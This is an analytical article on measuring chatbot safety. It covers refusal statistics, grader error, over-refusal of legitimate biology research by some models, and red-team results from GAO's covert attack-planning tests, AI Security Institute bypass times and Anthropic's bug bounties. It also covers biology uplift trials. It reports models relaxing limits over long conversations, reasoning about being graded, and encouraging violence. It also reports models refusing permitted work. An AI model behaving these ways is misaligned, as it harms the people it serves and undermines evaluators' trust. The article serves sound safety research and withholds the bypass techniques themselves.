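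An average over so many subjects can be high even when a model does badly on one of them. According to *Section 8*, an online summary of Anthropic's card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, that model replied harmlessly to 97.84% of harmful requests overall but failed more than a quarter of those about illegal drugs. With 16 categories of equal size, a 25% failure rate in one lowers the average by only 1.6 points. The effect would be just as small if the weak category were explosives, so readers concerned about physical harm need the rate for each category.

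Single requests are also easier for a model to handle than long conversations. Anthropic has another model play a user who steers a conversation towards harm over many turns, following a persona and tactics written by policy experts. In these tests, without a system prompt, Mythos 5.1 did about as well as Mythos 5 overall but worse on biological weapons, violent extremism and surveillance. Reviewers noticed that Mythos 5.1 sometimes relaxed a limit it had set earlier in the conversation. It was also slightly more likely to speak as an extremist when the user called the request an academic or historical exercise. The app's system prompt reduced most of these problems.

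Fable 5.1 is no longer Anthropic's newest model. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced its successor in November. Rates from different cards are hard to compare because Anthropic updates its prompts between releases and reruns older models on the new set, which changes their scores. The rows of the table can be compared with each other, but not with a percentage from a card published a year earlier.

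Comparisons between companies are even harder. OpenAI tests its models on difficult requests taken from real use and from human attackers. These produce more failures than a general set would, so a lower score on them doesn't necessarily mean a model is less safe. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, handles these requests more safely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol while refusing fewer harmless requests. It reports that Astra is also safer when it is working as an agent and someone asks it to help plan a violent attack. OpenAI also reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in a test of safeguard bypasses, up from 59% for Sol. Those requests concern cyberattacks, so the result is weak evidence of how Astra handles requests about explosives.

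Google's November 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro reported automated safety results and unjustified refusals as changes from the previous model. Readers could see the direction of each change but not whether the model failed one request in ten or one in a thousand.

### Grader errors and noise between runs

When failures are rare, a fairly accurate grader can produce most of the apparent failures by mistake. Suppose a grader catches a share *s* of harmful replies and correctly clears a share *c* of harmless ones. If the true harmful rate is *π*, the observed rate *q* consists of harmful replies it caught and harmless ones it flagged wrongly:

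*q = s × π + (1 − c) × (1 − π)*.

Solving for the true rate gives

*π = (q + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)*.

A hypothetical grader catches 90% of harmful replies and clears 98% of harmless ones. If it flags 5% of all replies, the harmful rate, corrected for the grader's errors, is 0.03 / 0.88, or about 3.4%. Out of 1,000 replies, roughly 34 would be harmful, and the grader would catch about 31 of them and flag about 19 harmless ones. If it flagged only 2% of replies, the corrected rate would be zero.

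System cards now report rates low enough for a grader's false alarms to matter. The 0.47% rate reported for Fable 5.1 in the Claude app could in principle come entirely from a grader that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 200. AILuminate's threshold of 0.1% requires a grader with even fewer false alarms, or people to check what it flags. The correction also works only if someone has measured *s* and *c* on similar replies, because a grader may be nearly perfect on blunt refusals and much worse on replies that decline one detail and supply another.

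The definition of harm can matter more than the grader's accuracy. Bin Safi found that only 116 of 548 on-topic replies to harmful requests contained specific, usable content, so counting every on-topic reply as harmful would have overstated the harm nearly fivefold.

Annotators agree well when they have a clear rule. In *SafeStart*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues (2026) had two annotators label 587 replies without knowing which version of a model had written them. They agreed on 97.3%. Annotators who both favor the same label will often agree by chance, so the researchers also reported a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. This implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 60% of the replies. Good agreement doesn't prove that the annotators were right, because both may have lacked the necessary expertise.

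*SafeStart* also measured how much scores vary when an unchanged model is retested. The researchers combined 159 prompts from *HarmBench* with 313 from *StrongREJECT* and reran seven models with the prompts in a different order. They used greedy decoding, which should give identical replies, but graphics processors handle requests in batches, and small rounding differences can change a token and then everything after it. Across 84 comparisons between reruns, the attack success rate moved by up to 2.75 percentage points, or 13 of the 472 replies.

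A one-point lead on a test of this size is therefore weak evidence that one model is safer. Larger sets reduce the margin of error, and Anthropic's are evidently large, since it reports a margin of 0.08 points for Fable 5.1 in the app. These margins reflect only chance variation between prompts and replies, not errors from a biased grader or an unrepresentative list of requests.

### What a clean score leaves open

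A model may pass every prompt in a test and still fail fairly often. If its true failure rate is *p* and the prompts are independent, the probability of seeing no failures in *n* prompts is *(1 − p)ⁿ*. The largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, at the usual 95% level, is the one for which this probability is 5%:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05*.

For small *p*, this gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. A test of 300 prompts with no failures is therefore still consistent with a failure rate as high as 1%. Lowering this limit to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 prompts with no failures.

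This works only if the replies are independent, and repeated replies to the same prompt are not. Weidener and colleagues wrote 15 openly harmful prompts that any well-trained model should refuse and collected five replies to each. Seven models refused all 75 times, and the researchers calculated that each model's true refusal rate was at least 95.1%, using a slightly stricter formula than 3/*n*. But a model that refuses a prompt once will probably refuse it again. If the five replies to each prompt always matched, the test would have only 15 independent observations, and the same formula would give a lower limit of about 80%.

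A small failure rate matters more when people can try again, as in the earlier example of 20 attempts at 2% each. In general, if one try succeeds with probability *p*, the probability that at least one of *k* independent tries succeeds is

*1 − (1 − p)ᵏ*.

With *p* = 1% and *k* = 100, this comes to 63%.

Because real tries are not independent, this figure can be too high or too low. Suppose that the 1% average comes from one request in 100 that the model always answers, while it always refuses the other 99. The figure is then too high for someone who repeats one of those 99 requests a hundred times, because they get nothing, and too low for someone who tries all 100 requests, because they are certain to succeed once. People also learn from refusals and change their wording, which raises their chances. The formula gives a rough idea of how fast small rates add up, but testing bypasses by hand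 gives better evidence of what persistence achieves.

Greedy decoding hides part of this problem because it shows only one of the many replies a model could give. Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, tried to measure the rest. For a request *x*, they define *harmful reachability* as the total probability of all replies *y* up to a certain length that a grader would call harmful:

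*H(x) = Σ p(y | x)*, summed over harmful *y*.

No one can list every possible reply, so one study built a tree of probable ones. At each step it kept the most probable next tokens, up to a fixed number, and followed each further. It then graded the texts at the ends of the branches and added up the probabilities of the harmful ones.

Four small open-weight models all had an attack success rate of 0% on 100 harmful requests with greedy decoding. On a reachability scale from 0 to 1, however, two Qwen models scored 0.004 and Mistral 7B scored 0.211. This difference matters because users can ask for another reply. If a single request has a 20% chance of producing a harmful reply, ten fresh replies give an 89% chance of at least one.

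The method counts discarded branches as unknown, so the score leaves out any harm in them. The discarded share can grow quickly. If each step kept 95% of the probability, a tree 20 tokens deep would cover only about 36% of it. Grader errors also affect the score. A few wrong labels could produce a score of 0.004, but probably not one of 0.211. The researchers also needed the probabilities of individual tokens, which the providers of leading hosted models generally don't reveal in full, and the four models they tested are at least a year and a half old. The general argument doesn't depend on those models, though. One refusal shows that a model can refuse, but measuring how reliably it does so requires repeated sampling or an analysis like this one.

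### Why refusal rates misrank models

It is tempting to rank models by how often they refuse. Weidener and colleagues showed how misleading that can be when a test includes legitimate work. In May 2026 their 19 models refused between 0.1% and 94.6% of the same protein-design prompts. To see whether a model refused the right ones, they used Youden's J, a measure from medical testing:

*J = share of high-risk prompts refused − share of harmless prompts refused*.

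A model that refuses everything and a model that refuses nothing both get 0. Perfect separation gives 1. The results for seven of the models, together with their refusals on the 15 openly harmful prompts, were:

| Model | All research prompts refused | Harmless refused | High-risk refused | J | Openly harmful refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.04 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100% | 0.23 | 100% |
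| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75.0% | 32.9% | 100% | 0.67 | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.8% | 57.9% | 87.7% | 0.30 | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.79 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 7.8% | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.13 | 96.0% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.9% | below 0.01 | 1.3% |

Kimi K2.6 looks the safest by refusal rate, and Grok 4.20 ranks seventh. Grok ranks first by J, while Kimi scores close to what a model that refuses everything would score. Claude Opus 4.5 already refused every high-risk prompt, so Opus 4.7 could not improve on those, and its additional refusals were mostly of harmless requests.

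J also has a weakness, because it counts every refusal of a high-risk prompt as correct. Those prompts were still framed as legitimate research, and a scientist may have good reason to design a protein that binds a toxin, such as to neutralise it. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview helped with most of this work and refused 96% of the openly harmful requests. A biologist might consider that the best behaviour in the table, but its J is only 0.13. The right ranking depends on whether models should refuse the high-risk prompts at all, which can't be determined statistically. Mistral Large 3 does badly either way, because it refused only one of 75 openly harmful requests.

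A yes-or-no score also doesn't capture partial answers. Nine of the 18 leading models often answered the high-risk prompts in part, with caveats and omissions. Such a reply can be a safe completion or can give away some of the harmful information, depending on what the model left out, so a grader has to read the content and not only look for an apology.

### Leaked prompts and recognised tests

Once a test set is public, its prompts can end up in the training data of later models, and a developer may train on them deliberately to improve the score. The model can then learn to refuse those prompts without becoming much safer on similar requests. *HarmBench* and *StrongREJECT* have been public since 2024, so a good score on them is weaker evidence that a new model is safe than it was for models released that year.

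Keeping prompts secret protects against this but makes the result harder to check. As a compromise, AILuminate publishes half of its prompts for practice and grades on the hidden half. Weidener and colleagues withheld their 15 openly harmful prompts and published only a digital fingerprint of each, so that another researcher who obtains the text can confirm it is the original. Testers can also reword known prompts and see whether the refusal rate drops, which would suggest the model had learned the wording. Similarly, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues tested a repair for weakened refusals on 889 requests they had not used to develop it.

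A prompt that has been kept secret may still look like a test, because requests in fixed sets tend to be short and blunt and to lack the history or purpose that real users supply. As noted earlier, models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on cases in which the model's written reasoning is about how it will be graded or rewarded. A week after publication, OpenAI added a warning to the card's discussion of alignment tests. The company wrote that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should consider the results together with the findings on test awareness.

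The effect of test awareness on harmful-request scores is uncertain. A model may refuse more carefully when a request looks like a test than it would with a real user, or it may answer more freely because nobody seems likely to act on the reply. Requests taken from real conversations, which OpenAI uses, reduce the problem, but they raise privacy questions and are usually unavailable to outsiders.

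### The bare model and the product

The same model can score very differently depending on how a company serves it. The elevenfold effect of Anthropic's system prompt is one example. Weidener and colleagues also varied the system prompt for five models on 36 of their prompts. The refusal rates of the two Anthropic models changed by at most 6.7 percentage points, while those of the other three changed by between 26.7 and 86.7 points. A published refusal rate for any of those three means very little without the system prompt used in the test.

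Changes made only for speed can also make a model less safe. Many open-weight models are made up of small subnetworks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. Operators can make such a model faster by using fewer. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues found that this raised one model's attack success rate from 46.6% to 65.0% under a known bypass wording. Based on human labels, the increase was 13.6 points instead of 18.4. The model's score on a general knowledge test fell by less than two points, so an operator who checked only accuracy would have missed the change. The increase in attack success was significant in three of the nine models they tested, and some others became safer.

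Classifiers create the largest gap. Weidener and colleagues reached Anthropic's models through the company's ordinary API, and safety policy was the stated reason for 99.8% of the refusals. They concluded that a filter, rather than case-by-case reasoning by the model, probably produced many of them. Their results therefore describe Anthropic's service, whereas the refusal rates in Anthropic's own table describe the model without its production classifiers. The two can differ greatly. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5 refused 0.01% of harmless requests through the API. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the testing firm Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions with the safeguards on. The questions differed, but that alone can't explain so large a gap.

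Fable 5 also hands some blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which complicates the grading. The firm Artificial Analysis included those answers in its scores. Vals AI published one set of scores that included them and another that counted every refusal as a failure. On a separate test of long tasks, the switch to Opus 4.8 appeared only in a log, so a grader who read just the replies would have credited Fable 5 with the older model's work.

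## Testers who try to get past the safeguards

In a fixed prompt test, a refusal ends the attempt, but a person who badly wants an answer changes the wording or the cover story and asks again, perhaps for days. Researchers imitate such a person in a practice called *red-teaming*. Their results have no natural percentage, so they record whether they found a bypass, how many hours it took, how much skill it needed and how widely it worked. Some bypasses work for only one question, while a *universal* bypass works on most requests in a whole category, so other people can copy it without repeating the work of finding it.

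### GAO's covert tests

In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, posed as ordinary customers and tried to get attack plans from Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini. They succeeded with each of the four in under 12 hours. GAO's account of the tests, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), is dated October 16 and was made public on November 18.

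GAO picked the four most used chatbots and, with the help of experts, chose two scenarios: a home-made bomb meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. It randomly assigned two chatbots to each scenario and tested each chatbot once.

*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the procedure more fully. The investigators opened individual accounts under invented identities, posing as people with little knowledge of AI. They began with prewritten prompts drawn from a US standards agency, the non-profit research organisation MITRE and academic studies. These prompts failed on all four chatbots, so all four would have passed a test limited to a fixed list. The investigators then improvised, basing each follow-up on the chatbot's last answer. They started on free accounts and later paid for three of the services to get higher usage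 limits. They planned to end each test once the chatbot had produced information that looked feasible, or after 24 working hours without any, but every test lasted less than 12.

In every test, the safeguards refused requests, removed information or suspended the account, but the investigators got past them with what GAO calls common techniques. The investigators already had what they wanted when one company suspended the covert account after testing had ended and two others deleted parts of the chat history the following day. GAO could not tell whether safeguards or errors caused the deletions.

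### How GAO checked the plans

In most prompt tests, a grader only reads the reply. GAO also checked parts of the plans in the real world. According to Brinsa, GAO investigators found and photographed suggested materials, checked whether buying them would trigger a reporting requirement, and visited suggested locations. They also consulted a bomb squad commander and a director at an association of electric companies. They built nothing, and they did not verify every step because of safety and time limits.

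In GAO's findings, "viable" means that a person could probably carry out a plan made with the information. The agency did not try to estimate whether the attack would then succeed. Mascaro (2026), in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*, reports that site visits revealed one map with roads in the wrong places and another plan that overlooked walls blocking the view. An attacker could also find such errors by visiting the site, though this would take time and risk drawing notice. Errors in the technical instructions for a bomb would be harder for a novice to spot, and GAO relied on its experts to judge those instructions.

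GAO sensibly withheld the bypass techniques, the link between each chatbot and its plan, and specific results that could help an attacker. As a result, outside researchers cannot repeat the tests or judge how much skill the "common" techniques needed. They also cannot infer that skill from the invented identities shown to the companies, because the person typing was a government investigator who could consult experts.

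### What the companies replied

GAO printed the four companies' comments as appendices. Anthropic did not dispute that a determined tester can get harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request, and wrote that it took the finding seriously. It also said that it could not verify GAO's results, although the agency had shared its findings with companies that asked, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). Google pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models, and OpenAI told ABC News that the testing had used an older version of ChatGPT. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said that it was working to improve safety with each release.

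According to Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026), the companies objected that GAO had no control group to show whether a search engine would have supplied the same material. SpaceXAI added that GAO had used a paid US account, which it treats as lower risk and moderates differently. This limits the finding about Grok to accounts of that type, but it is a weak defence because an attacker can also take out a subscription.

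Brinsa reports from OpenAI's letter that the company reviewed 325 ChatGPT replies and judged that three fell short of its current policy. That failure rate of 0.9% is low, yet the conversation as a whole gave GAO a plan it considered viable. Part of the explanation is persistence, since at that rate the repeated-try formula gives a 95% chance of at least one failure in 325 replies. Another part is that many pieces of an attack plan are harmless on their own. Asking when a public event takes place breaks no rule, so a grader who reads replies one at a time will pass the answer. OpenAI also did the grading itself, and a stricter grader might have counted more than three failures.

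### What four successes can support

GAO's testers got past the safeguards on all four chatbots, each from a different developer, in spring 2026. They did so within a working week and without specialised methods. One such bypass is enough to refute a claim that a product will not help plan an attack.

They do not give a rate. Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of IT and cybersecurity, said that the tests were not a statistically significant sample, as Lichtenberg (2026), in *Washington just caught 4 AI chatbots planning terror attacks*, reports. The arithmetic shows how little four tests can pin down. If a team of this kind succeeds against a chatbot with probability *q*, the chance of four successes in four independent tests is *q⁴*. Setting this equal to 5%, as in the earlier calculation for clean scores, gives

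*q = 0.05^(1/4)* ≈ 0.47.

Four successes in four tests are compatible with a true success rate of about one in two, if all four chatbots are equally easy to bypass. For any single chatbot, one success in one test is compatible with a rate as low as 5%. Even a precise value of *q* would apply only to investigators with up to 24 working hours, so it would not show how often a typical user with bad intentions succeeds.

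These results also cannot be used to rank the companies. GAO has not published which chatbot was A, B, C or D, and doing so would not help much because each chatbot faced only one scenario. A difference between A and C could come from the subject as easily as from the safeguards. A ranking would require several independent teams to test every chatbot on both scenarios. With ten teams, that would be 80 tests. At GAO's limit of 24 hours each, they would take up to 1,920 hours, or nearly a year for one full-time investigator.

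The companies' objection about search engines is also correct but incomplete. GAO itself says that the information was not new, and that the chatbots helped by assembling it within hours instead of weeks or months. This claim about uplift is plausible, but GAO timed only the chatbots, and measuring the time they save would require a controlled trial.

The companies say they have improved their safeguards since spring, but this is hard to assess for a similar reason. Newer models may well be more resistant, but checking that would require running the same scenarios again under the same stopping rule. Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the tests, plans a Senate hearing on AI risks for early 2027. She said that a major attack planned with AI will eventually happen unless Congress acts. GAO concluded that misuse is a growing risk. Both statements are about a trend, which a single round of tests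 can't show.

### How long experts need

Staff at the AI Security Institute, a British government body, repeatedly attack new models and record how long it takes to bypass their safeguards, which provides evidence of a trend. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two models released six months apart. For certain kinds of harmful request, experts needed 40 times as long to bypass the newer model's safeguards. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, this was the time needed to find a universal bypass, and it rose from minutes to several hours.

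In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), the leader of the Institute's testing team, gave the underlying hours and some further comparisons. The New York Times published a more recent figure in May 2026, in *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*.

| Target | Expert time to a bypass |
|---|---|
| Earlier of two models, six months apart | About 10 minutes |
| Later of the two models | About 7 hours |
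| Biological misuse | 5 hours |
| Other harmful content | 10 minutes |
| OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in spring 2026, hacking advice | About 6 hours |

Seven hours is 42 times ten minutes, which fits the Institute's factor of 40. But that factor compares only two models, and protection still varied between companies. The six-hour figure for ChatGPT concerns a different subject and perhaps a narrower bypass, so it is not evidence that progress then stopped.

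The gap between biological misuse and other content probably exists because developers have put more effort into preventing biological misuse. The classifiers described earlier target biological and similar weapons, so safeguards against requests about conventional explosives and attacks on substations may be weaker. If so, GAO chose two subjects on which the chatbots' safeguards were easier to bypass than they would have been on biological weapons.

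GAO's 12 hours and the Institute's seven measure different things, so the longer time doesn't show that GAO faced tougher safeguards. The Institute measures how long its team of specialists takes to find a general method. GAO's investigators needed only one plan each time, but their hours include getting every part of it. GAO also gives 12 hours as an upper limit and notes that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

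Even seven hours is not long for someone preparing a mass murder. Its value depends on how soon people give up. As a rough illustration, suppose that an expert is equally likely to find a bypass in every hour of trying and needs *m* hours on average. The probability of success within *t* hours is then

*1 − e^(−t/m)*.

If experts need ten minutes on average to find a bypass, one who tries for an hour almost always succeeds. If they need seven hours on average, the probability of success is 13% within one hour and 82% within 12 hours. Longer bypass times therefore stop far fewer patient people than impulsive ones. A novice would presumably need longer than an expert, unless somebody has already published a universal bypass that the novice can find and copy. In that case, how fast the developer closes the bypass matters more than how long the first tester took to find it. The Institute passes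 its results to the companies, which try to fix the problem and report back.

Davies reports that his team eventually bypassed every system it tested. Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Across models, general capability explained only about a tenth of the variation in resistance to bypasses (R² of 0.097), so developers can't count on more capable models being harder to misuse. Davies attributes gains in resistance to deliberate engineering work, so a company with weak safeguards could improve them without waiting for a better model.

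### Bug bounties

A government team has limited staff, but developers can get more attackers by running a *bug bounty*, in which they pay outsiders for weaknesses they find. Anthropic tested its first constitutional classifiers this way. Sharma and colleagues report that 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over about two months looking for a universal bypass that would get the model to answer ten forbidden questions in detail. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for such a bypass, but nobody found one.

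By the 3/*n* rule, no success in 3,000 hours is compatible with a rate of up to one universal bypass per 1,000 hours. But this calculation counts every hour equally, and the participants averaged about 16 hours each, much of it presumably spent trying the same first ideas. A thousand hours of attempts by beginners may be less likely to produce a bypass than ten hours by a specialist. The participants were also attacking the prototype with the 44% refusal rate, which was hard to bypass partly because it refused too many harmless requests.

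In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a version that refused much less. In an estimated 3,700 hours, 339 people tried to get answers to eight questions. Four of them got answers to all eight, one by using a universal bypass. The hours can't be meaningfully compared with those in the Institute's tests because the testers differed in skill. One universal bypass in 3,700 hours is still rare, but going from zero to one matters for a weapons filter because others can copy the method.

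In a bounty, unlike a covert test, participants know what the developer wants them to find, and the developer decides which results qualify for payment. Someone who finds a valuable bypass may also keep it or sell it elsewhere. Finding no bypass through a bounty is therefore weaker evidence of safety than finding one is of danger.

### A campaign group's test on violence

Some outside testers don't spend hours trying to defeat safeguards. In March 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a group that campaigns against online abuse, published *Killer Apps*, a test of how mainstream chatbots respond to users planning violent attacks. The researchers posed as users interested in, for example, school violence or a synagogue attack, and counted the replies that assisted them. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, Perplexity assisted in 100% of its replies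 and Meta AI in 97%.

These percentages are far higher than those in any system card, probably mainly because of how assistance was defined. In one published example, ChatGPT gave a map of a high school campus to a user interested in school violence. This was a real failure of judgement, since a careful person would not have handed over the map. But the map is easy to find online, and an ordinary search engine that ignored the user's stated interest would also have "assisted" nearly every time. GAO required much more, a plan that experts thought someone could carry out, so a 97% rate of assistance does not mean that Meta AI would have produced such a plan 97% of the time.

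The group's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, said that the chatbots can take a user from a vague impulse to an actionable plan within minutes. The assistance rates alone can't establish that, because a reply can help a little without making a plan workable. The test is stronger evidence that some chatbots keep cooperating after a user has revealed a violent interest, even when the user doesn't try to bypass the safeguards.

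It also recorded seven cases in which Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters, actively encouraged violence, including a physical assault on a politician the user disliked. Neither GAO nor the AI Security Institute set out to measure such encouragement. These replies may contain no technical information, in which case a grader looking for usable instructions would score them as harmless. For a user who already has a weapon but is still undecided, encouragement could be more dangerous than instructions.

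## Controlled trials of whether AI helps people with dangerous tasks

Researchers can use an *uplift trial* to test a claim such as GAO's that chatbots save weeks or months of work. They randomly split volunteers into two groups, called arms. Both arms can use the internet, but only one can use AI models. Both attempt a harmless task that requires much the same skills as a dangerous one, and graders score the results without knowing who had AI.

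Random assignment keeps the more able or motivated people from being concentrated in one group, and blind scoring keeps graders from favouring either group. Participants still know which group they are in, because there is no placebo for a chatbot, and their expectations may affect how well they do.

### Uplift as a difference and as a ratio

If a share *p_AI* of people succeed with AI and a share *p_0* succeed without it, researchers can express the uplift in two ways:

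*difference = p_AI − p_0*, and *ratio = p_AI / p_0*.

The ratio of success rates with and without AI can mislead when hardly anyone succeeds without it. In a hypothetical trial with 50 people in each arm, one person succeeds without AI and four succeed with it. The success rate is 2% without AI and 8% with it, a difference of 6 percentage points and a ratio of 4. The claim that AI quadruples success would depend on one person in the control arm. If two people there had succeeded, the ratio would have been 2, and if nobody had, it would have been infinite. The difference would have been 4 points in the first case and 8 in the second. Even if AI made no difference, chance would give the AI arm at least four of the five successes about 18% of the time.

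The expected-harm calculation that Clymer and colleagues proposed also requires the difference between the success rates with AI (*p_AI*) and without it (*p_0*), because *N* attempts with AI produce *N × (p_AI − p_0)* more successes than *N* attempts without it. A tenfold rise from one in a million to one in 100,000 adds nine successes per million attempts, while a doubling from 20% to 40% adds 200,000.

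### The 2024 trials

RAND, a research organisation, and OpenAI each published a trial in early 2024. RAND's *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024) describes teams of experts who played malicious groups planning a hypothetical biological attack. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had a language model. The full study, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), found that the models of the time did not measurably change the risk.

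VentureBeat reported that OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students, and randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4. According to OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy, too small to be conclusive.

Walsh (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that both trials had large limitations, which made them more useful for designing later research than for settling the question. RAND's trial had only 15 teams, so one unusually able team could have noticeably changed the average. Both trials also collected only written answers, and a convincing plan is not evidence that its author could carry it out.

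### A trial in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 novices worked in a laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Everyone took a four-hour course on using language models before being randomly assigned to one of two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 could use the internet, but with AI tools blocked.

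The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They used harmless materials to attempt five tasks that together resemble producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The organisers gave them goals but no instructions, and they had to choose the right supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. Staff assessed coded samples without knowing which trial group each sample came from.

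The main outcome, registered in advance, was success at all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people in the AI arm and five in the internet arm completed all three. The table gives the success rates with 95% confidence intervals, the ranges of values reasonably compatible with the data.

| Task | Internet only | AI plus internet | Difference in points (95% interval) | Ratio (95% interval) |
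|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Measuring liquids | 77.6% | 81.8% | 4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 18.4% | 15.6% | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a virus | 11.8% | 18.2% | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
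| Measuring RNA | 6.6% | 10.4% | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The difference in growing cells came closest, with a P value of 0.059, which means that if AI had no effect, chance would produce an advantage at least this large about 6% of the time. That test looked only for improvement, and one that also looked for harm would have given a P value roughly twice as large. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, AI's advantage in growing cells was significant (79.7% against 62.5%, P = 0.025). However, leaving people out after random assignment can make the two groups less alike, which weakens this evidence.

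AI did seem to speed up the work. People in the AI arm succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average (95% interval 1 to 11 days). The researchers also divided the four main tasks into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of these, the share of people who completed the step was larger in the AI arm. They then combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). The model gave an 86% probability that the true effect is positive. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the results, so the estimate is better treated as a hypothesis to test in the next trial than as a finding.

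The participants' records suggest why the gain was modest. The models gave usable step-by-step help with growing cells but often got the sequences and supplies for assembling DNA wrong. People with AI therefore requested their first materials sooner than those without it, but requested the correct ones at about the same rate. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it was less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

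### Larger gains on written tasks

Zhang, Knight and colleagues found a much larger effect in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), published the same month. Their novices answered difficult biology questions and did coding and design tasks on a computer, and they had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On one virology test, the average score rose from 5.1% to 27.7%, above the 22.2% that experts scored without AI.

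The 4.16 in the study's headline claim that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate is an odds ratio, not a ratio of accuracy rates. The odds of success are *p / (1 − p)*, so 5% corresponds to odds of 1 to 19 and 17% to odds of about 1 to 5. The ratio of 17% to 5% is about 3.4, and the difference is 12 percentage points. The effect is still large, and the interval for the odds ratio (2.63 to 6.87) is well above 1.

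The study collected many answers from a small sample. Ten people without a science background did all the written tests, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47 did the coding and design tasks, usually one each. Alternating makes it possible to compare each person's results with and without AI, but results from ten people may not carry over to others.

Developers' trials also point to larger gains than the laboratory trial found. In 2025 Anthropic tested how much Claude Opus 4 helped people plan the acquisition of biological weapons. After these and other tests, the company could not rule out a dangerous level of uplift, and it released the model with stricter safeguards. Zhang and colleagues call the uplift in these trials notable but point out that earlier trials of this kind had as few as eight to ten participants.

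Two trials of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 had more mixed results. In one, participants wrote better laboratory procedures for a difficult but already published virus than they had with earlier models. In the other, Anthropic asked biology PhD graduates to develop scenarios for a catastrophic attack. None produced a plan without critical flaws, but experts working with the model consistently produced largely feasible ones.

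### Why the results differ

The two studies of February 2026 both used models from mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so newer models can't explain the gap between their results. The type of task is a better explanation. If a model can produce the right answer on a written test, the novice only has to copy it, but in a laboratory the novice still has to keep cells alive, notice contamination and work out what went wrong.

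One result from Zhang and colleagues fits this explanation. On a long virology design task, people with AI scored 53% and people without it scored 58%. Both groups had been given the key scientific paper, so AI could no longer help by finding it. But faulty instructions and some refusals by the models also affected that task, so the result is weak evidence.

A trial's time limit also affects its result, because a person with a search engine may get as far as a person with a chatbot but take longer. In the laboratory trial, half of the AI arm had succeeded at growing cells by day 31, while the internet arm took until day 45 to get that far. A trial that ended after a month would have counted the slower half of the internet arm's successes as failures.

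Participants' limited skill with AI probably lowered the results in both studies. Models working alone often outscored the novices using them. On one molecular biology test, a model scored 49% and novices with AI scored 25%. In the laboratory, 40% of the AI arm never uploaded a picture, even though several tasks depended on judging how something looked. But people who used the models more did not do clearly better at growing cells, so heavier use would not necessarily have helped. Anthropic's more recent exercises pair biologists with specialists in using language models, so the results show what a well-organised team could achieve, not what a typical novice would.

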